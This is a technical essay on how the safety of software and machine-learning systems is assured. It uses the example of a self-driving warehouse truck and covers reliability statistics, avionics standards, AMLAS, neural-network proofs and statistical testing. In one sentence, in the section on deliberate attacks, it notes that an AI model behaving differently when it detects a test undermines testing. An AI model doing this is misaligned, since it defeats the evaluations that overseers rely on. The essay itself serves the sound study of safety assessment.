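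The result depends on several assumptions, including that the customer starts out ignorant. Another common way of representing ignorance, which gives more weight to values of $p$ near 0 and 1, would give a remaining chance of 2.4%. A customer who already trusted the method strongly would get a much lower figure, but mostly because of that trust, and Littlewood and Strigini doubt that anyone usually has good grounds for it.

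The formula also treats the projects as independent trials with the same chance of success, so the new project has to resemble the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini say there is no convincing way to measure how similar two projects are, such as building an automatic landing system and building a fly-by-wire system. If the supplier's 20 earlier trucks drove on fenced tracks, they are hardly relevant to a truck that shares its aisles with people.

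Finally, someone has to know that the earlier products met their targets. Few suppliers have enough data to show that 20 products each met a target as strict as 1 in 100,000, and a lack of customer complaints is much weaker evidence. For these reasons, Littlewood and Strigini think the formula is probably too optimistic.

### The record of airliner software

Commercial aviation offers about the best record a development standard could have. Its software guidance, DO-178B, came out in 1992, and DO-178C made minimal changes to the core in 2011. Daniels and Tudor report that 27,012 commercial jets were in service when they wrote. In nearly 30 years, nobody had attributed the loss of an aircraft in passenger service to software that was developed to this guidance but implemented its requirements incorrectly. They conclude that meeting the guidance's objectives has been "sufficient to address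 the software considerations in aircraft certification".

This argument comes at the end of a paper whose main purpose is to oppose statistical predictions of software failure. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, reply that an argument from 30 years of experience is itself statistical, and that Daniels and Tudor have not finished it. They agree that the record is "extraordinarily impressive". But Daniels and Tudor also offer their approach as evidence that new software is safe before it enters service, and to get there they would have to do three more things:

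- show that most of the systems really achieved the required rate, for which the usual figure is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours
- show that following the guidance was what achieved it
- estimate from the number of successes how likely the next aircraft type is to succeed as well.

A clean record for one type of aircraft is weak evidence that its software met a requirement of at most one failure per billion hours. According to Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, a system that fails at that rate has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. By the same arithmetic, a system ten times worse would have about a 37% chance of never failing in that fleet.

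It is also hard to know how much credit the guidance deserves, because pilots and backup systems prevent many software failures from destroying aircraft. Airbus, for example, uses separately developed programs for flight control, and Littlewood and Rushby know of no critical failure in the parts of those systems protected this way. They mention an October 2008 accident to an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, which they attribute to a poor algorithm for filtering out false spikes in sensor data. That software had no separately developed backup. The aircraft landed, so a count of aircraft lost would not include it.

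By the formula above, 50 successful types in a row would still leave about a 2% chance that the next type fails. Littlewood and Strigini expect that any honest estimate of this kind would almost certainly imply too high a chance of catastrophe over a type's lifetime, until evidence from testing and service lowered the estimate.

Their reply seems right about the logic. Still, the record rules out the more pessimistic views of development standards, since software that often departed from its requirements in dangerous ways would surely have destroyed an airliner by now. But the record is evidence about a mature industry with conservative designs and thorough accident investigation, so it would offer little support to a company that adopted the same paperwork for its first warehouse truck.

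### Correct software with unsafe requirements

Daniels and Tudor's count covers only software that failed to implement its requirements, so it excludes the 1993 Warsaw accident, in which the A320's software kept reverse thrust off exactly as specified. Another A320 overran the runway at São Paulo in July 2007. One of its thrust reversers was known to be out of action, and the pilot pulled only the other reverser's lever into reverse. A requirement that neither reverser deploy unless both levers were at idle or in reverse contributed to the accident.

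In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, the software also did what its requirements specified. MCAS, a system that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically, applied full nose-down trim when a sensor that measures the angle of the oncoming air failed.

Daniels and Tudor discuss all four accidents and conclude that requirements are the main weakness in avionics. This is a fair reading, but it narrows what the service record can support. The record suggests that aircraft developers are very good at writing software that matches its specification, but passengers also need the specification to be safe.

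The truck's operator is in the same position. The truck's programmers could perfectly implement a requirement to switch the scanner off at a pallet's recorded position, and reviewers could trace it to the right lines of code and a passed test. The truck could still drive into a worker who had just moved the pallet. The missed stop counts against the truck's safety claim whether the mistake was in the code or in the requirement.

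Daniels and Tudor recommend writing requirements in formal languages, so that tools can check that they are complete and consistent. Such checks would catch contradictory requirements, but a consistent set of requirements can still be based on a false assumption about where pallets are.

### When the behaviour comes from data

Conventional standards assume that people write down what the software should do and then write code that does it. Two of the main checks are therefore tracing each requirement to the code that implements it and measuring coverage, the share of the code that the tests have run. If no test has run the branch that handles a blocked scanner, that branch may contain a fault that the tests could not have found.

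Neither check reveals much about a neural network. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. One photograph of an empty aisle would fully cover the truck's detector. Tracing fails because no particular lines of code implement a requirement such as "detect people who are crouching". Whatever the network has learned about crouching is spread over many weights that people can't interpret. Both checks still work for the ordinary software around the network, such as the code that turns a detection into a braking command.

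Standards for machine learning therefore turn to the data and the training. A prominent method is AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, from the University of York. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, go through its six stages for an imaginary car that has to recognise stop signs:

1. **Scope.** The engineers work out what the car needs from its detector. It has to detect a stop sign in 95% of the video frames in which there is one within 80 metres, and report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames.
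2. **Requirements for the model.** They translate these needs into scores that they can calculate. The model needs a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and errors of position. It has to keep that score in given amounts of rain, fog, glare and obstruction.
3. **Data.** They collect separate images for development, internal testing and final verification, and explain why these are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. The images in the example come from Germany, so the engineers remove signs that British roads don't have. Too few images show heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones.
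4. **Learning.** They train many models, record the reasons for their choices and select the model with the best balance of missed signs and false detections.
5. **Verification.** They test the chosen model on images that played no part in its development. They include many difficult cases, such as half-hidden signs in fog and low light.
6. **Deployment.** They repeat the tests on the car's own computer, which may store the model's weights less precisely. They also monitor whether conditions on the road match their assumptions.

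At each stage the engineers add their reasons and evidence to a safety case. For the warehouse truck, this should force someone to ask whether the training images include people crouching behind pallets, and the answer might prevent an injury. But the safety case doesn't show how many of those people the detector misses. The verification results don't provide an estimate, because the engineers deliberately chose a disproportionate number of difficult images. A precision score of 0.90 also can't be converted into misses per 100,000 encounters. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that defining precise metrics for safety requirements and justifying the demands on the data are still open problems.

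Teams have applied AMLAS to systems including a sepsis treatment recommender, a wildfire alarm and automatic braking for pedestrians. Clinical use of another, a tool for diagnosing prostate cancer, exposed a hazard that its designers had missed. The tool could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The case studies show that engineers can follow the method and that it fits several industries. They don't compare failure rates with and without it, so there is not yet even a modest run of successes to put into the formula.

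In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard. Paterson and colleagues list it among the guidance that AMLAS has supported.

Europe's standards for AI in aviation are still proposals and drafts. EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency, told a conference in September that it had proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and new technical guidance in June 2026. EASA says the new guidance extends to reinforcement learning and to operations with no human present. A second proposal, which would write the general framework into the rules for particular areas of aviation, was due in 2026 (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). In September the agency was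 still moving towards such requirements (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) had set a target of June 2026 for ED-324, the industry's own standard for machine learning in aircraft, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how EASA planned to handle early applications in the meantime. It would accept only models that finish learning before they are used in flight, and none in components that need either of the two highest levels of assurance. The American regulator takes applications case by case. One of its trial cases was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to the pilot, who can ignore them. Both regulators have started with uses in which a wrong answer should do little damage. This suggests they don't yet regard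 a well-documented training process as enough for anything more dangerous.

### What a proof about a neural network proves

A proof is evidence about the product itself. For conventional software, engineers write a precise specification and use a tool to prove that the program satisfies it for all inputs, including those nobody would think to test. Daniels and Tudor report a 2018 trial in which the organisers planted 48 errors in designs for six car functions. Human reviewers, a conventional tool and a formal tool each found all 48. The formal tool also found a 49th error that nobody had planted, and was 60–80% faster. Tudor's company makes the formal tool, so an independent trial would be more persuasive.

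Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that a proof is not a guarantee, because it may contain a mistake and because it applies to a mathematical description of the product and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. They expected better tools to reduce mistakes in proofs, but saw no such remedy for inaccurate descriptions. In 2011 they complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Without such records, it is hard to say how much to trust a proof.

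A neural network raises an additional problem. Nobody can write a mathematical specification of "there is a person in this image", and if anyone could, there would be little need for a network. Engineers therefore prove something more limited, usually local robustness: starting from a particular image, no small change alters the network's answer. If $x$ is the image, $f$ the network and $\varepsilon$ the largest permitted change to any pixel, the property is

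$$f(x') = f(x)\quad\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$$

A high-definition image contains over six million numbers, so it is impossible to test every permitted change. One alternative is to calculate with ranges. Suppose a neuron computes $2a - b$, where $a$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The tool passes such ranges from layer to layer. If the lowest possible score for "person" is above the highest possible score for "no person", the tool has proved the property for infinitely many images at once. The ranges tend to widen at each layer, though, so in a large network this simple method often fails to prove properties that are true. More exact methods take much more computing.

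Changes to individual pixels are also a poor model of what happens in a warehouse or on a road. Paterson and colleagues describe DeepCert, a tool that can represent a more meaningful change, such as fog, by a single number. For each image in a test set, it can prove that the network gives the same answer at every fog level up to some limit. In their illustration, the stop-sign detector's precision falls below the required 0.90 once the fog level passes 0.5. If the car will never drive in fog that thick, this result supports the claim that the detector is precise enough in fog.

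This proof supports the car's safety only if several assumptions hold. The simulated fog has to resemble real fog. The network in the car has to behave like the one in the proof, even if its computer rounds numbers differently. And the images have to represent the signs the car will encounter, because the proof covers only those images and slight variations of them. If the truck's detector misses someone in a photograph, a robustness proof may show only that it would also miss them in slightly different light.

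The other obstacle is network size. Researchers keep improving these techniques, but Paterson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the techniques could not yet handle networks as large as those in many industrial applications. For now, a proof about the truck's detector would probably cover only some kinds of disturbance to some images. The scanner's software is a better candidate for proof because a rule like "if any distance is below three metres, command a stop" is short enough to specify and prove.

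### A component that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to turn such a proof into a probability. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which has two systems that can shut down the reactor. The primary one has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults. The secondary one is hard-wired and so much simpler that it might have no design faults, in which case it would never fail because of one. Littlewood and Rushby call such a component perfect. An assessor can't be certain that a component is perfect, but can estimate the probability that it is.

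Applied to the truck, the detector misses a person with probability $p_A$, and the monitor is imperfect with probability $p_B$. If the monitor is perfect, the truck always stops. If it isn't, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, namely that it fails every time the detector does. Then

$$P(\text{truck fails to stop}) \le P(\text{detector misses and monitor is imperfect}) = p_A \times p_B$$

If the detector misses 1 person in 1,000 and the monitor has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the truck fails to stop in at most 1 encounter in 100,000.

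Multiplying two failure rates would be valid only if the channels failed independently, which they probably don't. This calculation avoids the problem because $p_B$ is the probability that the monitor has a fault, not the rate at which it fails. Whether the monitor has a fault is the same in every encounter, so knowing it doesn't help predict whether the detector will miss the next person. A perfect monitor also handles both difficult and easy encounters correctly.

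The resulting figure of 1 in 100,000 is an average of two possibilities, so an actual truck need not fail at that rate. There is a 99% chance that the monitor is perfect and the truck never misses anyone. There is a 1% chance that the monitor is imperfect, and on the worst-case assumption the truck would then miss about one person a day.

Assessors have to justify the 1 in 100 figure. A record of earlier monitors built in the same way would give little support, since the $(n+1)/(n+2)$ formula requires 98 perfect ones in a row to reach that figure. Littlewood and Rushby expect the strongest evidence to come from examining and testing the monitor itself, including by formal verification. A single failure in testing invalidates the claim, and they say the component must then be replaced entirely. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, develops methods for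 deriving the probability from tests without failures, from the quality of the process and from proofs. The methods are deliberately cautious, and some of the results are very conservative. Zhao also considers "quasi-perfection", a weaker claim meant to address some shortcomings of models that require perfection.

A reason to doubt one channel can also be a reason to doubt the other. If the detector fails a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the monitor's developers may have misunderstood it too. Suppose there is an even chance that both teams understood the warehouse well, with $p_A$ at 0.0002 and $p_B$ at 0.002, or that both understood it badly, with $p_A$ at 0.0018 and $p_B$ at 0.018. The averages are still 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but the average of the products is 1.6 in 100,000, higher than the 1 in 100,000 obtained by multiplying the averages.

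Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a separate probability, $C$, that some shared mistake defeats both channels:

$$P(\text{truck fails to stop}) \le C + p_A \times p_B$$

They think $C$ could plausibly be as low as 1 in 10 million for a system that shares very little, but suggest 1 in 100,000 to be cautious. This is also the recommended limit for shared causes of failure in British nuclear systems. With the cautious value, the truck's total is 2 in 100,000, twice what its operator claims. Improving the monitor would not help enough, because $C$ alone already equals the claimed rate. The operator would need evidence that the channels share almost nothing that could fail, whether brakes or assumptions behind the requirements.

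The sensor is a more immediate difficulty. A proof about the monitor's software takes the laser's reported distances as given, so it does not cover a dirty lens or someone leaning out from a shelf above the beam. Littlewood and Rushby's definition of perfection applies to the whole design of the channel, so a proof of the code is only part of the case that the monitor is perfect. If the laser sweeps only at shin height, the operator already knows that the monitor will miss a person leaning out above the beam. The probability that the monitor is imperfect is then 1, and the bound on the truck's failures rises to the detector's own rate, 1 in 1,000.

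The operator could add a second laser at chest height, or claim perfection only for people who cross the beam and count the others separately. Suppose that 1 encounter in 10,000 involves someone outside the beam, and that the detector misses 1 in 10 of them because they are in awkward positions. These misses would add 1 missed stop per 100,000 encounters. The operator can get both figures only by observing people in the warehouse and testing the detector on them.

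## What test results can show

The operator can measure how often the truck fails without understanding why, by having people step into its path and counting the missed stops. If the truck stops every time, the strength of the evidence depends on the number of encounters and how the operator chose them.

### How many encounters are enough

Let $p$ be the chance that the truck misses a stop. Assume that it is the same in every encounter and that the encounters are independent. The chance that the truck stops correctly $n$ times in a row is then

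$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

A truck exactly at the claimed bound of 1 in 100,000 would get through 100,000 encounters without a miss 37% of the time, so a clean run of that length is weak evidence. For 95% confidence, the run has to be so long that a truck at the bound would complete it at most 5% of the time:

$$e^{-pn} \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

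For 99% confidence, $\ln 100$ replaces $\ln 20$ and the answer is about $4.6/p$. The truck therefore needs about 300,000 encounters without a missed stop for 95% confidence, which takes 300 days, or about 460,000 for 99%. Daniels and Tudor reproduce a table from IEC 61508 that is based on the same two multiples. An operator with only one week of 7,000 encounters without a missed stop could claim, with 95% confidence, that the truck misses a stop in at most about 1 in 2,300 encounters.

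A missed stop doesn't have to end the test, as long as nobody changes the truck in response. For a test that allows one miss, the condition becomes $e^{-pn}(1+pn) \le 0.05$, and the test has to be longer:

| Missed stops | Encounters for 95% confidence | Encounters for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 461,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 | 664,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 | 841,000 |

The operator has to choose a row before the test starts. If it plans for 300,000 encounters but extends the test to 474,000 after one miss, a truck whose miss rate is exactly at the bound has a second way to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

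These tests also often reject good trucks. A truck that is twice as safe as claimed has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 encounters without a miss. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, therefore limits both the risk of accepting a bad system and the risk of rejecting a good one. To keep the 95% confidence and give the truck that is twice as safe an 80% chance of passing, the operator would need about 1.9 million encounters, with up to 12 misses allowed. One truck would take more than five years to complete them.

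### What a clean record predicts

The operator may also want to know how long a clean record will last. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini worked this out for someone who knows nothing about a system except that it has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. As in their calculation for a run of successful projects, they start by treating every possibility as equally likely, here every failure rate $\lambda$. A system with rate $\lambda$ survives $t_0$ hours with probability $e^{-\lambda t_0}$, so the weighted average is now:

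$$P(\text{no failure for another } t) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\; t_0\, e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

When $t = t_0$, this probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. After 300 days without a failure, the truck has an even chance of 300 more, but only about a 1 in 13 chance of another ten years.

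Littlewood and Strigini admit that nobody is really this ignorant. But they say that other ways of representing ignorance make little difference, and that the methods behind the $3/p$ rule generally give results within a factor of ten of theirs. Strong beliefs held before the test do make a difference. In one of their examples, an assessor concludes from 1,000 hours without a failure that a system has an even chance of lasting another million. To reach that conclusion, the assessor had to give it a 46% chance before the test, a belief that could only come from engineering evidence.

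### A billion hours and a thousand demands

Aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is reasonable for a fleet, although no single aircraft flies for nearly that long. A thousand aircraft fly about 100 million hours in 30 years, so a system that just meets the target has a 10% chance of failing somewhere in the fleet. If each aircraft has ten such systems, the fleet would have one catastrophe on average, or ten if the target were ten times weaker.

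By the $3/p$ rule, testing for this target would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years with one aircraft. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider an even stricter target, a one in a billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. One copy of a system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years, but they note that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

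Testing faster than real time helps only when the system is usually idle. If a system receives one input a month, and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, testing to Butler and Finelli's target would take 16 days. But a flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so there is no idle time to skip.

They also tried reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the faults that testers have already found and fixed. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

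Sizewell B's primary protection system had a much easier target, 1 failure in 1,000 demands. Showing that a system meets this target takes only 3,000 demands without a failure for 95% confidence, or 4,600 for 99%. According to Littlewood and Strigini's 2022 reply to Daniels and Tudor, statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that the system met it. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997) describes this testing as an afterthought. The expensive part was a test rig with a good enough simulator of the reactor. Licensing required dynamic testing anyway, so making it statistical added little to the cost.

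A reactor protection system is also unusually well suited to this kind of test. Demands on it may come a year apart, so the outcome of one should not affect the next. Its reliability target could be modest because the hard-wired secondary system backed it up. According to Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 article, the station's protection as a whole had to fail less than once in 10 million demands. Showing that by testing alone would take 30 million demands without a failure.

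The truck is between these two cases. One truck needs 300 days, and ten trucks would need a month if each encountered people at the same rate.

### When the numbers hold

The formulas apply only to tests that meet certain conditions. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) gives the usual ones: the testers draw demands from real use, keep the configuration fixed, reset the system between demands and judge each outcome against a specification. All of these are easy to get wrong in a warehouse.

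Drawing encounters from real use is difficult because it would be unsafe to let an unproven truck drive among staff for 300 days. The operator could use dummies, or have someone follow the truck with a stop button. It could also mount the camera on an ordinary forklift and run the detector without letting it control anything. Strigini and Littlewood describe a similar method, which ensures realistic inputs, for factories that already have an older control system. But every substitute differs from real use in some way. Dummies don't behave like staff who walk around looking at their phones, and a forklift driver may slow down at corners where the truck would not.

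Testers also have to reproduce how conditions occur together. Strigini and Littlewood give the example of hospital software: if testers chose sex and pregnancy separately, some test patients would be pregnant men. For the truck, suppose that 10% of encounters happen in dim light and 10% involve reflective vests. If testers choose light and clothing separately, the two occur together in 1% of tests. But if only the night shift wears vests, and it works in dim light, they occur together in 10% of real encounters. A detector that misses 1 in 1,000 people wearing vests in dim light, and nobody else, would miss 1 in 100,000 people in the tests and 1 in 10,000 in the warehouse.

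A change in warehouse layout can also make a sound test result out of date. In the earlier example of two channels that tended to fail in the same encounters, barriers at the rack ends cut the truck's missed stops from 8 in 100,000 to 8 in a million. If the operator tests the truck with the barriers in place and later removes them to fit in more racks, the miss rate rises tenfold.

Averages over several sites can hide such differences. Suppose a supplier tests the truck in ten warehouses, and it fails to stop 0.5 times per 100,000 encounters in nine of them and 5 times in the tenth. The average is 0.95, which meets the claimed rate of 1, but staff in the tenth warehouse face five times that rate. Strigini and Littlewood think an average is good enough for predicting a supplier's total losses, but useless for deciding whether to license a particular dangerous plant.

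The operator also needs a reliable way to tell whether the truck has failed. Software testers call whatever makes this judgement an oracle. If the oracle detects only a share $c$ of the failures, the operator needs $3/(cp)$ trials without a detected failure instead of $3/p$. For example, if staff report only half of the missed stops, the operator needs 600,000 encounters without a report.

It is worse if the oracle has the same weaknesses as the truck. If the truck's own log records an encounter only when the detector or the scanner detects somebody, it will omit every case in which both missed the person. The truck could then have a perfect record however many people it nearly hit. A camera on the ceiling would be a better oracle, because it can see people behind the racks. False alarms from an oracle are less serious because, although investigating each one is expensive, they don't make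 the truck look safer than it is.

Changing the truck during the test is another problem. After a missed stop, the supplier will want to retrain the detector, and retraining can change its answers to images unrelated to the miss. Strigini and Littlewood report that the nuclear industry has cautiously restarted the evaluation from zero in such cases. If the supplier retrains the detector every three months, one truck will collect only about 90,000 encounters per version. The best claim those encounters could support with 95% confidence is a miss rate of 1 in 30,000.

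Fixing the known fault does not justify counting the old encounters. Daniels and Tudor compare two programs that have each run for 10,000 hours. The first has never failed, while the second has failed ten times and had all ten faults fixed. Neither program has a known fault now, but Daniels and Tudor would expect the second to keep failing in new ways.

A reliability growth model can make some use of test data from earlier versions of a program, but most such models assume that every fix works. Strigini and Littlewood apply one to data from Bell Labs, where testers fixed each fault as they found it. After 40 failures and 6,380 seconds of running, the program's expected running time before the next failure was about 289 seconds. After 130 failures and 74,364 seconds, it was 1,054 seconds. Nearly twelve times as much testing had made the program less than four times as reliable, because the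 faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first.

Finally, the trials have to be different enough to count separately. If the detector receives 30 images a second and an encounter lasts five seconds, 300,000 images come from only 2,000 encounters, which support a bound of about 1 in 670. Staged tests can have the same problem. Suppose a tester sets up 3,000 scenes and repeats each one 100 times with the same person, clothes and lighting. If all the repeats of a scene succeed or fail together, the 300,000 runs count as no more than 3,000 trials and support a bound of 1 in 1,000.

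Strigini and Littlewood suggest choosing trials far apart in time or making each trial longer. For example, the operator could treat a whole shift as one trial, but would then need a bound on the chance of a missed stop per shift.

### Can software failure be random?

Daniels and Tudor think this approach gives people too much confidence in most software. The formulas assume a Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials with the same chance of failure each time. Daniels and Tudor accept that this assumption may hold for a simple interlock with no memory, such as a rule that stops the truck when anything is within three metres. But most programs have a memory, and their surroundings change.

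One of their examples is the program, mentioned earlier, whose counter makes it fail after 65,535 correct answers. By then a tester would have high confidence in it. Another is a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it starts running on 1 March 2016, it will work for 35,040 hours, until the end of 28 February 2020, and fail the next day.

In *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, Ladkin (2022) replies that Daniels and Tudor never define a trial. A trial needs a known starting state, an input and an outcome. If the testers reset the counter before each trial, it never overflows, and earlier trials don't affect later ones.

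Suppose the truck's controller has such a counter and adds one to it at every encounter. If the operator restarts the truck every night, both during the test and in service, the fault does no harm and the test result is correct. If the operator restarts it nightly during the test but leaves it running in service, it will fail on day 66, and the test could not have revealed this because the truck never ran for more than a day without a restart. If the truck has to run for months without a restart, each trial has to last that long too, which makes testing far more expensive.

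Ladkin responds to the leap-year example by arguing that the date is an input to the program. Running the program on past dates supports no conclusion about dates it has never received, so nobody should have had high confidence in the program. Littlewood and Strigini call the failure to sample all the dates on which a system will run "a textbook mistake". A tester could avoid this mistake by setting the clock forward.

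I would class both examples as misuse of the model.

Ladkin agrees with Daniels and Tudor that it is also a mistake to read a number of hours off the table in IEC 61508 without checking whether the table's conditions hold. He mentions many anecdotes about clients who want to do this.

Other objections to the statistical model are that trials may depend on each other in ways that no reset removes, and that the chance of failure may drift over time. Littlewood and Strigini accept that a Bernoulli process is sometimes the wrong model, but point out that statisticians have more general ones, including some in which the chance of failure varies. Deliberate attacks are harder to handle. Daniels and Tudor mention hidden functions that a malicious person can trigger. Ladkin replies that if the triggers arrive at random, the failure rate already includes them, but concedes that otherwise they are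 difficult to model. An attacker who knows which cases the truck's detector misses will choose those cases. A general-purpose AI model that behaves differently when it detects a test causes a similar difficulty.

Daniels and Tudor also object that running a million copies of a program for an hour each is different from running one copy for a million hours. Ladkin thinks the two are equivalent if each consists of a million proper trials. He seems right about trials that start from the same state and sample the same conditions. But testing ten trucks throughout June would not reveal a lens that clouds over after six months, or the effect of low winter sun through the loading doors. The objection is a good reason to check what a short test has left out.

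Their best point is that it is very hard to identify everything a program depends on. Ladkin himself gives an example in which experimenters jammed GPS signals in the North Sea and took a ship through the area. The ship's radar stopped working. Its manufacturer said the radar didn't use GPS, but one small component turned out to rely on GPS timing signals.

Random sampling gives some protection against such surprises, because whatever varies in the warehouse also varies in the test, even if nobody has thought of it. But it doesn't protect against changes that happen only after the test ends. For example, a 300-day test that starts in January ends in October, before any temporary staff arrive for Christmas.

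The replies show that software failures can be treated as random when the conditions hold. Even Butler and Finelli, who think testing can't establish aviation's target, model software errors as a random process driven by the inputs. Giving up on statistics would also mean disregarding evidence from past use. Ladkin describes a company whose industrial sensors have not had a software failure in decades. The sensors are older than the current edition of IEC 61508, which nominally requires the company to rewrite their software before using them in a new safety-critical application, even though the new software would have no track record.

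### Simulated and deliberately hard tests

A computer that can simulate an encounter in a tenth of a second can simulate 300,000 in a little over eight hours. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini accepted that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, but said the main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment and the oracle can be trusted.

Small omissions from a simulator matter more as the claim gets stricter. Suppose the simulator leaves out a situation that occurs in 1 in 50,000 encounters, such as someone carrying a large mirror, and the truck always fails in it. The truck could pass every simulated test and still miss 2 in 100,000 real stops, twice its bound of 1 in 100,000. If the bound were 1 in 1,000, the same omission would hardly matter.

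Timing can also differ. If the simulator waits for the detector to finish with each image, the tests won't show that the truck's own computer is sometimes too slow. If the same engineers write the simulator and the truck's requirements, one misunderstanding can affect both. Strigini and Littlewood warn that tests with such a simulator might be unable to detect the resulting fault.

Testers can also save time by concentrating on encounters in which the truck is likely to fail. This is a good way to find faults, but it doesn't show how often they would occur on the road. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) describes an aircraft warning that sounds too late for one combination of altitude, descent rate and distance from the ground. Regulators would also need to know how often aircraft in the fleet encounter that combination.

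Realistic tests can be good at finding the faults that matter, because they are more likely to reveal a fault the more often it causes failures. Strigini and Littlewood mention a synchronisation fault that delayed the first Space Shuttle launch. It had more than a 1 in 100 chance of causing a failure on each mission, so 300 realistic simulated missions would have had at least a 95% chance of revealing it.

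Hard tests can contribute to a failure rate if the testers reweight the results to match real use. They divide encounters into types, measure the miss rate for each type and multiply it by that type's share of real encounters:

$$P(\text{miss}) = \sum_i P(\text{miss} \mid \text{type } i)\; P(\text{type } i)$$

In the example without barriers, 1% of encounters were hard, and the truck missed about 0.8% of the people in them. Suppose the operator stages 10,000 hard encounters and 10,000 ordinary ones, and the truck misses 81 people in the hard encounters and nobody in the ordinary ones. Dividing 81 by 20,000 gives a miss rate of about 4 in 1,000, which is fifty times too high because half the staged encounters were hard. Multiplying the hard miss rate by 1%, the actual share of hard encounters, gives the correct rate of about 8 in 100,000. Random testing would have taken about a million encounters,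 or nearly three years, to produce as many misses.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the weights. If 2% of real encounters are hard, the estimate doubles. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which applies this method to groups of AI agents, estimates the weights from usage logs and carries their uncertainty through to the result. If the warehouse layout changes, the operator can redo the calculation with new weights instead of repeating the tests, as long as the miss rate within each type of encounter stays the same.

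Reweighting also can't make up for a lack of ordinary encounters. The 10,000 ordinary encounters without a failure support a bound of only about 1 in 3,300 for that type, which makes up 99% of the truck's work. Strigini and Littlewood warn that strong hunches about which situations are safe can be misleading. They think that when testers expect no failures at all, it may well be best to keep the mix of tests the same as in real use. To support a bound of 1 in 100,000 from test results alone, the operator still needs about 300,000 ordinary encounters, however many hard ones it stages.

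## How engineering evidence and test results combine

The operator needs 300,000 encounters without a missed stop only if it relies on test results alone. It usually knows a good deal about the truck before the first test, such as how the monitor works and which parts the two channels share. Bayesian inference, a standard method for revising beliefs given new evidence, can combine this knowledge with the test results. The assessor uses the engineering evidence to estimate how likely the truck is to be safe enough, then updates that estimate with the test results.

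Suppose the assessor thinks the truck misses either 1 person in a million or 1 in 10,000, and considers both equally likely. A truck with the lower miss rate would get through 10,000 encounters without a miss 99% of the time, and one with the higher rate 37% of the time. If the truck gets through all 10,000 without a miss, the probability that it has the lower rate rises from 50% to 99/(99 + 37), or 73%.

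In reality the miss rate could have any value, so a full calculation starts from a curve that gives the probability of every possible rate. Engineering evidence rarely supports a whole curve. An inspection of the interlocks might persuade the assessor that the truck is very probably safe, but not that a rate of 3 in a million is twice as likely as 5 in a million. The common advice is to pick a standard mathematical curve. Strigini objects in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs* that this forces engineers to pretend to know more than they do, which can make the results seriously overoptimistic.

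Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much the curve describing an assessor's starting belief can affect the amount of testing needed. An assessor who starts by treating every failure probability as equally likely needs 4,602 demands without a failure to be 99% sure that a system will handle the next 46. Salako and Muhammad kept only three facts from that starting belief (how likely the failure probability is to fall in each of three ranges) and assumed the worst about everything else. The assessor then needed 46,861 demands, about ten times as many, because the calculation no longer relied on details of the curve that nobody had defended.

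### The worst case for the truck

In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend instead of a whole curve, and the method finds the lowest confidence consistent with those beliefs. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) develops the method for experts who can give only one point on the curve, such as "I am 80% confident that the truck misses at most 1 person in a million". *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) presents a version for self-driving cars.

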